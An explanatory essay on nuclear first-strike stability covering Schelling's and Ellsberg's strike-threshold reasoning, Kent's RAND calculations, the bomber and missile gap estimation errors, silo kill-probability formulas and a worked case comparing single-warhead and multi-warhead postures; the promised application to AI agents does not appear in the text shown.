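# First-strike stability: how the models are calculated, tested and applied to AI agents

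## What first-strike stability means and how it is calculated

First-strike stability is a concept from nuclear strategy. Two armed rivals have it when, in a crisis, neither would gain much by attacking first instead of waiting and perhaps being attacked. The concept addresses the risk of a war that nobody wants. Suppose both governments prefer peace to any war, but believe that if war comes, the side that strikes first will suffer less. Each then has to guess whether the other is about to attack, knowing that the other is making the same guess. If both are afraid enough, one may attack just to avoid being struck first.

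The economist Thomas Schelling described this predicament in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (1958), a paper for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that did much of its early work for the US Air Force. He asked whether two rational players who understand their situation could still fall victim to it. *Keynes Goes Nuclear* (Wilson, 2019), a history of the idea, retells the paper's opening example. A homeowner comes downstairs at night with a gun and meets a burglar who also has one. Both would be content for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the homeowner is about to shoot, the homeowner may suspect that the burglar thinks so, and so on. They may end up in a gunfight that neither wanted.

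### First strikes, second strikes and deterrence

A first strike is an attack meant to destroy much of the other side's forces before they can fire. *Studying First-Strike Stability with Knowledge-Based Models of Human Decisionmaking* (Davis, 1989) applied the term to large nuclear attacks on an opponent's homeland, excluding small terrorist attacks and demonstration shots. A second strike is retaliation with whatever forces survive. Counterforce attacks target weapons, while countervalue attacks target what the enemy values, such as population, industry and leadership. A first strike is usually counterforce, at least in large part, because the attacker wants to weaken the retaliation that threatens its own cities.

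Deterrence means discouraging an attack by threatening to retaliate, so it depends on the weapons that would survive an attack rather than on all the weapons a country owns. This was the main point of *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (Wohlstetter, 1958). The journalist Richard Rovere had argued that even with ten thousand warheads and missiles, the Soviet Union would be insane to attack a United States that had ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist at RAND, replied that the ten bombs would deter an attack only if they could reach their targets. He put each bomber's chance of surviving the attack on it at around one in a million, even if the ten were kept at separate sites in extremely strong shelters.

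Survival is also only one of six hurdles on Wohlstetter's list. A retaliatory force must operate in peacetime at a bearable cost and without accidents, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. Most first-strike calculations concentrate on survival, but a force that survives can still fail to retaliate because nobody is left to give the order.

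### Kent's objection to ordinary deterrence analysis

Glenn Kent, a retired Air Force general who worked at RAND, argues in his memoir *Thinking About America's Defense* (RAND, 2008) that the usual test of deterrence made the wrong comparison. During the Cold War, American analysts asked whether the Soviet Union would lose more than it could gain from a nuclear war. They compared its losses from attacking with its losses from leaving things as they were, which they set at zero. Since a fairly small number of surviving American weapons could do enormous damage, the answer was nearly always reassuring.

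Kent had a "nagging concern" about this. In a crisis, Soviet leaders might expect an American attack. Their expected loss from waiting would then be what the Soviet Union would lose by going second, multiplied by the probability of that attack, rather than zero. American leaders would face the same calculation about a Soviet attack.

An invented example shows how much the change matters. Suppose that, on a scale from 0 (peace) to 100, war costs a country 60 if it strikes first and 80 if it goes second. The ordinary test compares 60 with 0, so the country stays at peace. Kent's test compares 60 with the expected cost of waiting, which is 80 times the probability of attack, so it favours striking first once that probability passes 75 percent. If the cost of going first falls to 20, the ordinary test still favours peace, but Kent's test favours striking first once the probability passes 25 percent.

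Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at RAND, had worked out this threshold almost three decades before Kent's studies. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, gave each government two options, strike or wait, and three outcomes to value: no all-out war, a war in which it strikes first, and a war in which it strikes second. With $U$ for the value of each outcome, the probability of attack at which a government is indifferent between striking and waiting is

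$$q^* = \frac{U_{\text{peace}} - U_{\text{first}}}{U_{\text{peace}} - U_{\text{second}}}$$

Ellsberg called this the "critical risk", but a plainer name is the strike threshold. When peace has no cost, the threshold is the cost of going first divided by the cost of going second, or C1/C2. The formula also covers cases where peace does have a cost, for instance because a country is losing a limited war or facing an uprising at home. If peace has a cost of 10 on the scale above, the threshold drops from 25 percent to about 14 percent.

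Ellsberg used the scheme to criticise a proposal to station unprotected, slow-reacting American missiles in Europe. The missiles would be easy to destroy on the ground, so they would add almost nothing to American retaliation and would make a Soviet first strike only slightly worse for the Soviet Union. But they would add a good deal to an American first strike, so Soviet leaders would have more reason to expect one and more to lose by waiting for it. Both changes would give them more reason to strike first, and an analyst who compared a Soviet first strike only with peace would overlook these effects.

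*A Calculus of First-Strike Stability* (Kent, DeValk and Thaler, 1988) treats first-strike stability as a more demanding standard than deterrence. It defines first-strike stability as the condition in which neither superpower perceives the other as motivated to strike first in a crisis. In his memoir, Kent acknowledges that this standard can conflict with a government's other goals. If a country can limit damage to itself by striking first, that ability weakens first-strike stability. The American promise to defend allies was another source of conflict, because it relied partly on Soviet fear that a war in Europe would get out of control.

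### Why calculate only part of the problem

Kent distinguished first-strike stability from crisis stability, the broader condition in which a crisis is unlikely to end in an attack for any reason. Leaders under stress may misjudge the enemy's intentions or act on a false report, and Kent did not believe anyone could quantify such things. First-strike stability concerns the structure and posture of the forces (how many weapons, on what launchers, at what level of alert), which Kent thought could be quantified. Kent reasoned that many things can make a crisis get out of hand, but governments can at least keep the layout of their own arsenals from being one of the main ones.

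This division of labour is sensible, but it risks leading people to mistake the part they can calculate for the whole. *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (Acton, 2013) calls first-strike stability necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability, and suggests that Cold War analysts dwelt on silos and missile accuracy partly because these were easy to quantify. Davis went further and argued that the standard calculations measure only "force-posture stability", leaving out factors that would probably matter more to real leaders, such as desperation or a fatalistic belief that war has become inevitable. Davis wanted "first-strike stability" to mean the probability that no first strike happens over a long period, such as a century. Unlike the force calculations, that definition accounts for how small risks add up. If each of fifty independent crises carries a 1 percent chance of a first strike,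 the chance of at least one is roughly 40 percent.

Davis still thought the narrower calculations were useful for comparing force structures. Such comparisons rank postures without estimating the probability of war. Kent mostly used the calculations this way, without claiming to know how stable any situation was in absolute terms.

Some critics rejected the whole approach. In 1988 Wohlstetter himself, with Stephen Prowse, objected that it rests on a mistaken belief that countries go to war mainly because they wrongly expect an attack. Acton answers that its advocates never believed this. In his account, politics brings two countries to the brink of war, and the question is whether their weapons then make war more likely. That seems right as far as it goes, but Acton concedes a different weakness, which is that Cold War analysts concentrated on massive strikes against the enemy's forces. A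 frightened government might be more likely to use a few nuclear weapons to scare its opponent into backing down, and only Russia has anything close to the forces needed for a massive strike against US forces.

Acton defines arms-race stability as the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force out of fear that an opponent would gain a meaningful advantage by striking first in a future crisis. In one of his examples, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned in early 1962 that the United States had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer. This appears to have been part of the reason he sent missiles to Cuba. Analysts usually use "strategic stability" to mean both crisis stability and arms-race stability.

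### Where the idea came from

The calculations began with the question of where to base bombers. In *Selection and Use of Strategic Air Bases*, Wohlstetter, Hoffman and colleagues (1954) examined a plan for a force of about 1,600 B-47 medium bombers and their reconnaissance versions, plus a smaller number of heavy bombers. In peacetime, most of the force would sit on 30 bases in the United States. In wartime, the medium bombers would move to about 70 overseas bases, much closer to both Soviet targets and Soviet bombers. They expected most of the force to be seriously damaged on the ground, and recommended keeping the bombers at home and using the overseas bases only for short refuelling stops.

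That work dealt with an enemy armed with bombers. Wohlstetter's follow-up, which RAND issued in 1956, notes that the earlier work came before long-range missiles were a serious threat. The follow-up relied on getting American bombers into the air within minutes of a warning, but a force that reacts to every warning will also react to false ones. Wohlstetter therefore proposed a "fail-safe" procedure, under which bombers would fly to a set point and go on only if they received a further order. By October 1957, Wilson writes, the Strategic Air Command was putting up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert. Soviet officials complained publicly that a mistake could start a war.

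Schelling wrote the surprise-attack paper between February and April 1958, and in it he modelled the danger as two fears that reinforce each other. Wilson argues that the idea of stability came from Schelling's training as an economist, since in economics a stable system returns to its resting point after a disturbance. He also argues that Wohlstetter and others then attached the word to basing policies they already favoured. Gavin (2026) reports in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that historians still disagree over whether Schelling, Wohlstetter or the strategist Bernard Brodie had the idea first. Schelling later credited Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* as a profound influence, although it came out shortly after his own paper.

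The most elaborate calculations of first-strike stability date from the 1980s. In March 1983 President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative, a programme to build defences against ballistic missiles. Its supporters argued that such defences would make the nuclear relationship more stable. Kent doubted this, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop the weakened retaliation of a country that had just lost most of its missiles. A country with such a defence could expect to survive only if it struck first, which Kent called "conditional survival".

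Three RAND teams worked on first-strike stability at about the same time: Kent with Randall DeValk and David Thaler, Dean Wilkening with Ken Watman, and Russ Shaver with Jim Thomson. Kent and Thaler published their full method for offensive forces in *First-Strike Stability* (1989). Kent and Thaler (1990) extended it to missile defences in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* and concluded that nationwide defences, built in competition with the other side's missiles, generally erode first-strike stability. Kent's team did hundreds of these calculations on handheld calculators, and he believed that working by hand taught them more than a large computer model would have.

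### The steps of an analysis

Kent's team worked mainly on the first four steps below. The other steps draw on game theory, the study of arms races, history and psychology.

1. Estimate each side's forces, which gives an inventory of weapons with their locations, accuracy and state of alert, and a margin of error for each figure.
2. Work through a first strike by each side against the other's weapons, which gives the number of weapons both have left as the attack grows larger.
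3. Convert the remaining weapons into damage and the damage into costs, which gives C1 and C2 for each side, four numbers in all.
4. Combine the four costs into a stability index (Kent and Thaler multiplied the two sides' C1/C2 ratios), which gives a single figure for comparing postures.
5. Vary the assumptions, which shows whether the ranking of postures depends on a guess.
6. Add each side's beliefs about the other, which shows how much fear it would take to make an attack look better than waiting.
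7. Add bargaining, which shows whether there is a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting when going first pays.
8. Follow the forces over several years of building and rebuilding, which shows whether a stable posture is likely to last.
9. Compare the results with past crises and with experiments, which gives some idea of how far real decision-makers behave as the model assumes.

### A worked case

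In a hypothetical example, two identical countries have 1,500 nuclear warheads each. Of these, 500 are on submarines at sea, where the other side cannot find them, so they survive any first strike. The other 1,000 are on missiles in silos, whose positions the other side knows.

The silo force is either posture A, in which each country has 1,000 missiles with one warhead apiece, or posture B, in which each has 100 missiles with ten warheads apiece. A missile whose warheads can each hit a different target is called a MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle). Both kinds of missile have existed. Kent's memoir lists 550 Soviet SS-11 missiles in mid-1983, counted at one warhead each, and 308 SS-18s, counted at ten.

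| | Posture A | Posture B |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads at sea | 500 | 500 |
| Warheads in silos | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Warheads per silo missile | 1 | 10 |
| Silos an attacker must hit | 1,000 | 100 |
| Total warheads | 1,500 | 1,500 |

Both countries always have the same posture, so the results for one also apply to the other. A and B would be equal under a treaty that limited only the number of warheads. Kent, DeValk and Thaler found that the types of forces and their posture affect stability more than total numbers, and the example isolates that effect by changing only how the silo warheads are packed.

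## Estimating the other side's forces

In the worked case, each country knows that the other has 1,500 warheads and knows where 1,000 of them are. Real governments have to estimate the number and locations of the other side's warheads, and their mistakes affect every later step of the calculation. Between 1955 and 1961, American intelligence agencies forecast hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers and then hundreds of long-range missiles. In both cases the real force was a small fraction of the forecast.

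### The bomber gap

In April 1955, Western observers in Moscow watched rehearsals for the May Day air parade and saw as many as ten Bisons, a new four-engine jet bomber, flying in formation. The previous year's parade had included one. According to the National Security Archive's *May Day* (1955), a briefing for the National Security Council, the US Air Force reasoned that ten Bisons in the air at once meant at least 17 existed, so production had probably begun in August 1954. From this it projected 55 Bisons by the end of 1955 and 247 by the end of 1957.

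At an air show that July, American attachés counted 28 Bisons in three formations, and Air Force analysts assumed that about twice as many existed. *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, an official CIA history, concludes that the same ten aircraft apparently flew past more than once. The journalist Fred Kaplan says that nobody has confirmed the repeat passes, in a chapter reprinted in Bird and Bird's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*.

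The sightings seemed to support a more elaborate calculation, which Kaplan describes. Analysts worked out the floor space of the Bison factory in Moscow, partly from captured German aerial photographs. They assumed that the factory ran two shifts, that its output would rise with experience according to the "learning curve" American aircraft makers used, and that a second factory would open in a couple of years. They calculated that the Soviet Union would have about 500 intercontinental bombers by the early 1960s. American targeting studies had concluded that it would need roughly 500 to attack its presumed targets in the United States, and the match made both numbers look more reliable than they were.

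In March 1956 a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement of the American intelligence agencies, put the Soviet force at about 40 Bisons and 35 Bears, which were turboprop bombers. It forecast 400 Bisons and 300 Bears by mid-1959.

A group of CIA economists under Edward Proctor then tested one assumption behind the Air Force's figures, that the factory built Bisons in batches of ten. Photographs showed tail numbers ending in 10 to 14, 20 to 24 and 30 to 34, but never in 15 to 19 or 25 to 29. The manufacturing dates on the aircraft left no time for the missing ones to have been built. The batches were therefore of five, and output was about half the official figure. Spy flights also supported the lower figure. An account of the U-2 programme posted by the CANDE Museum reports that flights in July 1956 found no Bisons at any of the nine bomber bases they photographed. The White House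 turned down Air Force requests for more B-52 bombers because of this evidence.

CIA's *Desirability of Interim Revision of Estimate on Soviet Heavy Bomber Strength* (1957) estimated that Soviet units probably had 35 to 45 Bisons and 30 to 40 Bears by May 1957. The forecast for that summer had been about 90 Bisons and 130 Bears. *Memorandum From John Eisenhower to Goodpaster*, which compared the 1957 and 1958 estimates for the White House, shows that the forecast of heavy bombers and tankers for 1960 dropped from 400–600 in the first to 100–200 in the second. CIA's *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1962) put the force in mid-1962 at 170 to 200, including 100 to 120 Bisons. That conflicts with the official history, which says that the Soviet Union built fewer than 100 Bisons. On either count, the force was no more than about a quarter of the 700 forecast for 1959.

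### The missile gap

The Soviet Union announced its first successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched the satellite Sputnik in October. By Kaplan's account, Air Force analysts then changed "bombers" to "ICBMs" in their forecast and kept the number 500. *SNIE 11-10-57*, a special estimate from that December, projected that up to ten prototype missiles would be ready for use between mid-1958 and mid-1959. It put the possible Soviet force at 500 by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961, according to the CIA's internal post-mortem, *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970). In August 1958 the agencies postponed the possible date for 500 to 1961 or 1962, in an estimate included in the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*.

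From February 1960 the main estimates counted launchers as well as missiles, since a missile without a launcher cannot be fired in a first salvo. Three of them appear in collections from the State Department's Office of the Historian: *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964* (February 1960), *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* (August 1960) and *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (September 1961). The June 1961 figures and the later count of what the Soviet Union actually had come from a history by the CIA analysts Leonard Parkinson and Logan Potter, which Bird and Bird also reprint.

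| Date of estimate | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1961 | Soviet ICBM launchers, mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 (range across agencies) | about 50–200 | 200–700 |
| June 1961 (majority view) | 50–100 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 (current strength) | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | 91 |

The June 1961 estimate had already cut the mid-1961 figure by half or more, and the September estimate cut it again, to a quarter or less of the June figure. American analysts had been trying to prove that the Soviet Union had not deployed many missiles, but U-2 flights had covered too little of the country to do it. The flights stopped after Soviet forces shot down a U-2 on 1 May 1960. In August 1960 a Corona satellite returned more usable photography of the Soviet Union than all 24 U-2 flights combined. In the summer of 1961, satellites photographed missile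 complexes under construction that closely resembled installations at the Soviet test range. Analysts now knew what a launch site looked like, and could see that many of the places they had suspected were not launch sites.

Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel who spied for Britain and the United States, reported in the spring of 1961 that the missile gap was a hoax. He said that Khrushchev wanted to give the impression of a huge missile programme that barely existed, but he warned that many missiles would come eventually. Parkinson and Potter judge that his word alone could not have settled the matter. His report did weaken the assumption behind all the forecasts that the Soviet Union would deploy its first ICBM, the SS-6, in large numbers. The SS-6 was enormous and burned a supercooled fuel that crews could not store in the missile for long. American analysts concluded that in about 1958 Soviet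 leaders had decided to build only a few and wait for a better design.

The new photographs still showed a Soviet threat. The September 1961 estimate confirmed some 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most of them within range of targets in Europe.

### How the estimates went wrong

Much of the error came from assuming that Soviet leaders had ordered as many missiles as their factories could make. According to a footnote in the August 1958 estimate, its figures of 100 and 500 missiles were "selected arbitrarily" to measure capacity and did not predict stockpiles. Few people outside the agencies saw the footnote. When Defense Secretary Thomas Gates told Congress in January 1960 that the agencies now estimated what the Soviet Union intended to build, senators demanded to know why the method had changed.

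The agencies had no direct evidence of Soviet intentions either, so they partly inferred them. For the February 1960 estimate, they calculated how many missiles the Soviet Union would need for various purposes, including severe damage to American bomber bases, and used the results to help judge how many it planned to have. Using that forecast in a first-strike calculation is circular, since the Soviet force then looks suited to a first strike partly because someone assumed it was meant for one. Six months later the agencies conceded that such calculations depended too heavily on their assumptions to be a reliable guide to Soviet goals.

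Analysts also expected Soviet planners to make the choices Americans would. *Knowing Your Enemy* (Balzer, 2024) describes how James Schlesinger criticized this habit as a RAND analyst in the 1960s, before he became defense secretary. Americans remembered Pearl Harbor and had long experience of fighting overseas, so they gave priority to intercontinental weapons. Soviet planners remembered the German invasion of 1941 and spent heavily on air defenses and on weapons that could reach Europe. The same habit later led to the opposite mistake, underestimating Soviet intercontinental forces. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara thought the Soviet Union would see, as he did, that nuclear superiority was pointless, and would stop competing. By 1975 it had 1,572 ICBMs, while the United States had stopped at 1,054.

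The American military services had a stake in estimates of the Soviet missile force. A large Soviet force would justify a large American one, which the Air Force would operate, and the Air Force's estimates were consistently the highest. The Army and Navy, which competed with the Air Force for money, gave the lowest figures in August 1960. Kaplan writes that others discounted those figures partly because the motive was so obvious. The Army and Navy figures were the closest to the truth, though still far too high for 1961. A service's interest in an estimate is a reason to check it, but doesn't show whether it is wrong.

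The hardest problem was interpreting a lack of evidence. By August 1958 the CIA had detected only six Soviet ICBM tests. Thomas Lanphier, who worked for the company that made the American Atlas missile, insisted that there must have been more, because his company needed at least 20 tests before a missile was ready for use. The CIA eventually agreed that so few tests did not fit the forecast, but concluded that the count was right and the forecast was wrong. It cut the forecast only gradually. In 1960 a working group reviewed about 95 possible launch locations and could confirm only the known test range. One CIA analyst estimated that a programme on the predicted scale might need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. The Army's intelligence chief objected in the August 1960 estimate that dismissing this negative evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".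 The CIA post-mortem confirms that the estimators had refused to treat the lack of evidence as a sign that the missiles did not exist.

How much an empty search should count depends on how likely it was to succeed. Suppose that satellites have photographed half of the places where missile sites could be, and that analysts would recognise any site in the pictures. A single site has a 50 percent chance of escaping. Ten sites, located independently of one another, would all escape with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or about one in a thousand. Partial coverage can therefore rule out a large force long before it can rule out a small one. In September 1961 the agencies had good coverage of just over half of the likeliest areas, and the top of their range, 25 launchers, allowed for a few complexes that they had missed. (The inference relies on launch sites being big and slow to build, which would not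 hold for software that a rival can copy.)

### Effects on the first-strike calculation

Overestimating Soviet missiles made American bombers look easier to destroy on the ground. That raised the apparent American cost of going second (C2) and lowered the apparent Soviet cost of going first (C1), since fewer bombers would be left to retaliate. Both changes lower a strike threshold and would make a stability index look worse. The Air Force's interests encouraged overestimates, as did confusing capacity with intention and discounting negative evidence. The Army's and Navy's interests encouraged lower estimates. Expecting Soviet planners to think like Americans led to overestimates of the Soviet force in the 1950s and, in the 1960s, to underestimates of its future growth.

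Because the 1960 forecasts overestimated the Soviet missile force, an analyst relying on them would also have missed how vulnerable that force was. The few Soviet ICBMs stood at sites with no protection against a nearby nuclear explosion, and by the autumn of 1961 the United States was finding out where those sites were. Soviet leaders probably had more reason to fear an American first strike than Americans had to fear a Soviet one. This bears directly on Khrushchev's decision to send missiles to Cuba.

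Fear of the gaps shaped what the United States built. Bird and Bird count about a dozen strategic attack programmes that it started or accelerated after the Soviet launches of 1957. The Air Force spread its bombers over more bases and kept some in the air, and the United States later deployed Minuteman missiles in hardened silos and Polaris missiles on submarines. Kaplan argues that the Air Force accepted dispersal and airborne alert because both justified more bombers, and resisted underground shelters for bombers because they might have weakened the case for the other two. Hardening, dispersal and submarines made American retaliation harder to prevent, which was useful even though the forecast that made them seem urgent was wrong. But the growing number of American missiles gave Soviet planners more to worry about.

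### Why totals mislead

The phrase "missile gap" encouraged people to compare two totals instead of asking, as Wohlstetter did, what would survive an attack. Estimates from the time show that totals could make US forces look either safer or more vulnerable than they were. The United States had a large bomber force, but on so few bases that, by Kaplan's account, about 100 Soviet ICBMs could have demolished almost all of them. Yet according to the February 1960 estimate, even with 400 to 500 missiles on launchers, the Soviet Union would still have to expect retaliation from bombers in the air, protected missile sites, aircraft carriers and submarines.

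A useful force estimate records how many weapons there are, which ones the enemy can find, and which of those it can hit. In the worked case, suppose one country learns to track the other's submarines and can sink them all at once. The other country's total stays at 1,500 warheads, but the number certain to survive a first strike falls from 500 to zero.

### Working with uncertain estimates

An analyst should use a range for each input and run the whole calculation at both ends. The range should allow for the possibility that an assumption shared by all the forecasters is wrong. In February 1960 every agency thought that more than 200 launchers in mid-1961 was unlikely, and the lowest estimate was about 140, but the actual number was 4. The agencies had all assumed that the SS-6 would go into wide service, so their range didn't cover the possibility that it wouldn't. RAND's strategists also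 used too narrow a range. They had seen forecasts of 500 ICBMs and thought it cautious to test their conclusions with 150 or 250, not knowing that some agencies expected only 50.

A useful way to test a conclusion is to find which input would have to be wrong to reverse it. In August 1960, the CIA director's preferred forecast and the Air Force's both implied that Soviet missiles could threaten American bomber bases from the start of 1961. The Army and Navy forecast implied a threat to cities but not to the bomber force. Whether the United States faced the threat of a disarming strike in 1961 depended on how widely the Soviet Union was deploying one unwieldy type of missile, which reconnaissance could check.

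President Eisenhower did something like this when talk of a missile gap spread in 1958. He asked an aide, General Andrew Goodpaster, to find out what had become of the bomber gap. Goodpaster found that the old estimates had assumed a second Bison factory, which never appeared, and production rates that turned out to be false. Kaplan writes that Eisenhower then felt secure in resisting the alarm about missiles.

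## Calculating what survives a first strike

Once analysts have an inventory of weapons, they model an attack on it, one type of target at a time. They need to know how likely a warhead is to destroy its target and how many of the victim's weapons would be destroyed with it.

### Kill probability

The kill probability, p, is the chance that one warhead destroys the one target it attacks. For a missile silo, p depends on the warhead's explosive yield, its accuracy, and the hardness of the silo. Analysts usually express accuracy as the circular error probable (CEP), the radius of a circle around the aim point in which half of the warheads land. Yield and hardness together set the lethal radius R, the largest miss that still wrecks the silo. If misses follow a bell curve centred on the aim point, then

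$$p = 1 - 0.5^{(R/\text{CEP})^2}$$

Suppose the lethal radius is 300 metres and the CEP is 200 metres. Then p is 0.79, close to the 0.8 the worked case will use. The lethal radius grows roughly with the cube root of yield, so doubling the yield raises p to only 0.92. Halving the CEP raises it to 0.998, and an attacker would need eight times the yield to get the same result without better accuracy. If hardening the silo cuts the lethal radius to 200 metres, p falls to 0.5.

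Kent's RAND memoir gives a similar measure for a whole missile, $ny^{2/3}/c^2$, where n is the number of warheads, y the yield of each and c the CEP. Both formulas give accuracy so much weight that a fairly small warhead with good guidance can seriously threaten silos.

Missiles also fail to launch, and warheads fail to explode. The simplest correction is to multiply p by the reliability of the weapon, so a p of 0.8 with 90 percent reliability becomes 0.72. (In the worked case, 0.8 already includes reliability.)

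### Several warheads per target

If r warheads attack a silo and each succeeds or fails independently, the silo survives only if all of them fail. The probability of that is

$$(1-p)^r$$

If p, the probability that one warhead destroys a silo, is 0.8, the silo has a 20 percent chance of surviving one warhead, a 4 percent chance of surviving two and a 0.8 percent chance of surviving three.

When an attacker has fewer warheads than silos to hit, some silos go untargeted, and the average chance of survival is $1 - rp$. For example, 500 warheads against 1,000 silos leave 60 percent intact. The Los Alamos paper *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements* (Canavan, 2001) uses this formula below one warhead per silo and the power formula above it. The power formula slightly underestimates survival when the number of warheads per silo isn't a whole number, because a silo can't receive part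 of a warhead. At 1.5 warheads per silo it gives 9 percent survival, but if half the silos receive one warhead and half receive two, 12 percent survive.

Each additional round of warheads destroys fewer silos. In a hypothetical case from Kent's RAND memoir, Soviet warheads attack 1,000 American silos, and each warhead has a 0.7 probability of destroying its target. The first thousand warheads destroy 700 silos. By the same arithmetic, a second thousand would destroy 210 more and a third thousand 63.

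### Warheads that fail together

The power formula assumes that warheads succeed or fail independently, which is doubtful for several reasons. Suppose one missile in ten fails, and each warhead that arrives has a 0.8 chance of destroying its silo. A silo targeted by two warheads from different missiles has an 8 percent chance of surviving. That chance rises to nearly 14 percent if both warheads come from the same missile, because one failure removes both. An attacker would therefore want to target each silo with warheads from different missiles.

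Warheads can also interfere with one another, which strategists call fratricide. The first explosion at a silo produces radiation, blast and a cloud of debris, any of which may destroy a second warhead or push it off course. The attacker can try to make both arrive at almost the same moment, which takes very precise timing, or wait for the debris to clear, which gives the victim time to launch. If fratricide halves the second warhead's kill probability from 0.8 to 0.4, 12 percent of silos survive a two-warhead attack instead of 4 percent.

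Errors common to the whole attacking force could matter more. No country has fired hundreds of missiles at another's silos, and test flights follow different routes from those used in a war. A guidance flaw that appeared only on the wartime routes could make every warhead miss in the same direction, so aiming a second warhead at the same silo would not help much.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a common flaw makes the entire attack fail, and that otherwise p, the chance that one warhead destroys its silo, is 0.89. The overall chance is still 0.8. But if two warheads attack each of 100 silos, the expected number of survivors is 11, compared with 4 if warheads failed independently. The average of 11 is also a misleading forecast, because about one silo survives nine times out of ten, and all 100 survive one time in ten. An attacker who cares about the worst outcome should find the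 attack much less attractive than the independent calculation suggests.

A defender's missiles can also share a flaw that prevents their use in retaliation, even if they survive an attack. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) describes US intelligence reports from early 2024 that corruption had left some Chinese silos with lids that would keep missiles from launching properly. That spring, satellite images showed covers over more than 30 silos at one field, probably for repairs.

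### Submarines, bombers and mobile missiles

The survival of mobile weapons depends mainly on whether the attacker can find them in time. Analysts usually assume that only submarines at sea survive, so the share at sea matters more than the size of the fleet. Bombers survive if they take off before the attack arrives. The United States took its bombers off alert in 1992 and put their nuclear weapons in storage, so few would be ready to retaliate after a surprise attack.

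An attacker who cannot locate mobile missiles can only bombard the area where they might be. Suppose the launchers could be anywhere in 10,000 square kilometres, and each explosion destroys launchers over 30 square kilometres. Then 100 warheads, spaced so that their effects don't overlap, destroy about 30 percent of the launchers. Dispersing the launchers over twice the area would halve the losses.

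Adding up the survivors gives the force available for a second strike. Canavan writes it, in slightly different notation, as

$$S = QmM + nN$$

Here M is the number of vulnerable missiles, m is the number of warheads on each, and Q is each missile's chance of survival. N is the number of missiles the attacker can't reach, and n is the number of warheads on each of those.

Estimates of what survives depend heavily on how much warning the analyst assumes. According to Kristensen and colleagues, China probably stores nearly all its warheads apart from its missiles, so a surprise attack could leave many launchers with nothing to fire. But they think an attack would more likely follow rising tension, which would give crews time to fit the warheads. They also argue that even a large nuclear power could not destroy every launcher hidden in tunnels across China's mountains. A careful analyst would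 run one calculation for a surprise attack and another for an attack after days of warning.

Kent's team found that putting forces on alert improves first-strike stability, contrary to the common view that it makes war more likely. Sending submarines to sea or moving mobile missiles out of their garrisons leaves an attacker with fewer easy targets. Kent still preferred forces that are hard to destroy even when they aren't on alert, because leaders don't have to act in a crisis to protect them. The finding covers only the force calculation, which leaves out the possibility that a frightened opponent will mistake these movements for preparations to attack.

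Silo missiles can also escape destruction by launching before the attacking warheads land, a policy known as launch on warning. The Pentagon believes that China is moving towards it. Kristensen and colleagues describe a 2021 exercise in which a Chinese missile battalion learned that an enemy strike would "kill" it in five minutes. Its commander skipped the usual evacuation and ordered an immediate launch. They caution that such exercises do not prove a change of policy. If an analyst assumes that launch on warning works, almost every silo missile escapes destruction, but there is still a danger of launching because of a false alarm. The worked case therefore assumes that the victim waits out the attack.

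### Drawdown curves

A drawdown curve shows how many weapons each side has left as a first strike against the other side's forces grows. Kent developed these curves as early as 1970, while running the Air Force's studies and analysis office. According to the RAND memoir, his graph put Soviet weapons on the horizontal axis and American weapons on the vertical one. Both curves started from the two full arsenals, with one showing an American first strike and the other a Soviet one.

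The attacker starts with the targets that offer the most for each warhead used. In Kent's order, these are submarines in port, then bombers on the ground, then missiles in hardened silos, and finally the areas that bombers escape through and submarines patrol. A single American submarine in port might hold 80 to 100 warheads, which makes it a very valuable target. Once it is at sea, an attacker could use hundreds of warheads on its patrol area and still miss it. The attacker may well stop before the last targets and keep the remaining warheads in reserve or use them on cities and industry.

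Kent shaded "keep-out zones" along the two axes, where one side would have few weapons left to retaliate. Kent called the instability acute if each side could push the other into such a zone by striking first. The boundaries were notional at this stage, since the graph shows the number of weapons but not how much harm they would do.

For silos, the slope of the curve comes from a simple formula. If each silo missile carries m warheads, the kth warhead aimed at a silo destroys, on average,

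$$m\,p\,(1-p)^{k-1}$$

enemy warheads. This is the exchange ratio for that round of the attack. Above 1, the attacker destroys more warheads than it spends. Below 1, it disarms itself faster than it disarms the victim.

### The worked case

Each country starts with 1,500 warheads, 500 of them safely at sea. The kill probability is 0.8, and the attacker can use any of its warheads against silos.

| Attack so far | Warheads spent | Attacker has left | Victim has left | Exchange ratio, latest round |
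|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posture A, one warhead per silo | 1,000 | 500 | 700 | 0.8 |
| Posture A, a second warhead on half the silos | 1,500 | 0 | 620 | 0.16 |
| Posture B, one warhead per silo | 100 | 1,400 | 700 | 8 |
| Posture B, two warheads per silo | 200 | 1,300 | 540 | 1.6 |
| Posture B, three warheads per silo | 300 | 1,200 | 508 | 0.32 |

In posture A, where each silo missile has one warhead, the attacker uses 1,000 warheads to destroy 800. The two sides start level, but the attacker ends up with 500 warheads to the victim's 700. Firing the last 500 makes the attacker's position worse, since they destroy only 80.

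In posture B, where each silo missile has ten warheads, 200 attacking warheads destroy 96 of the 100 silos and the 960 warheads in them. The attacker has 1,300 warheads left and the victim has 540. Firing a third warhead at each silo would use another 100 warheads to destroy 32 more, so an attacker who wants the largest numerical advantage fires only two per silo.

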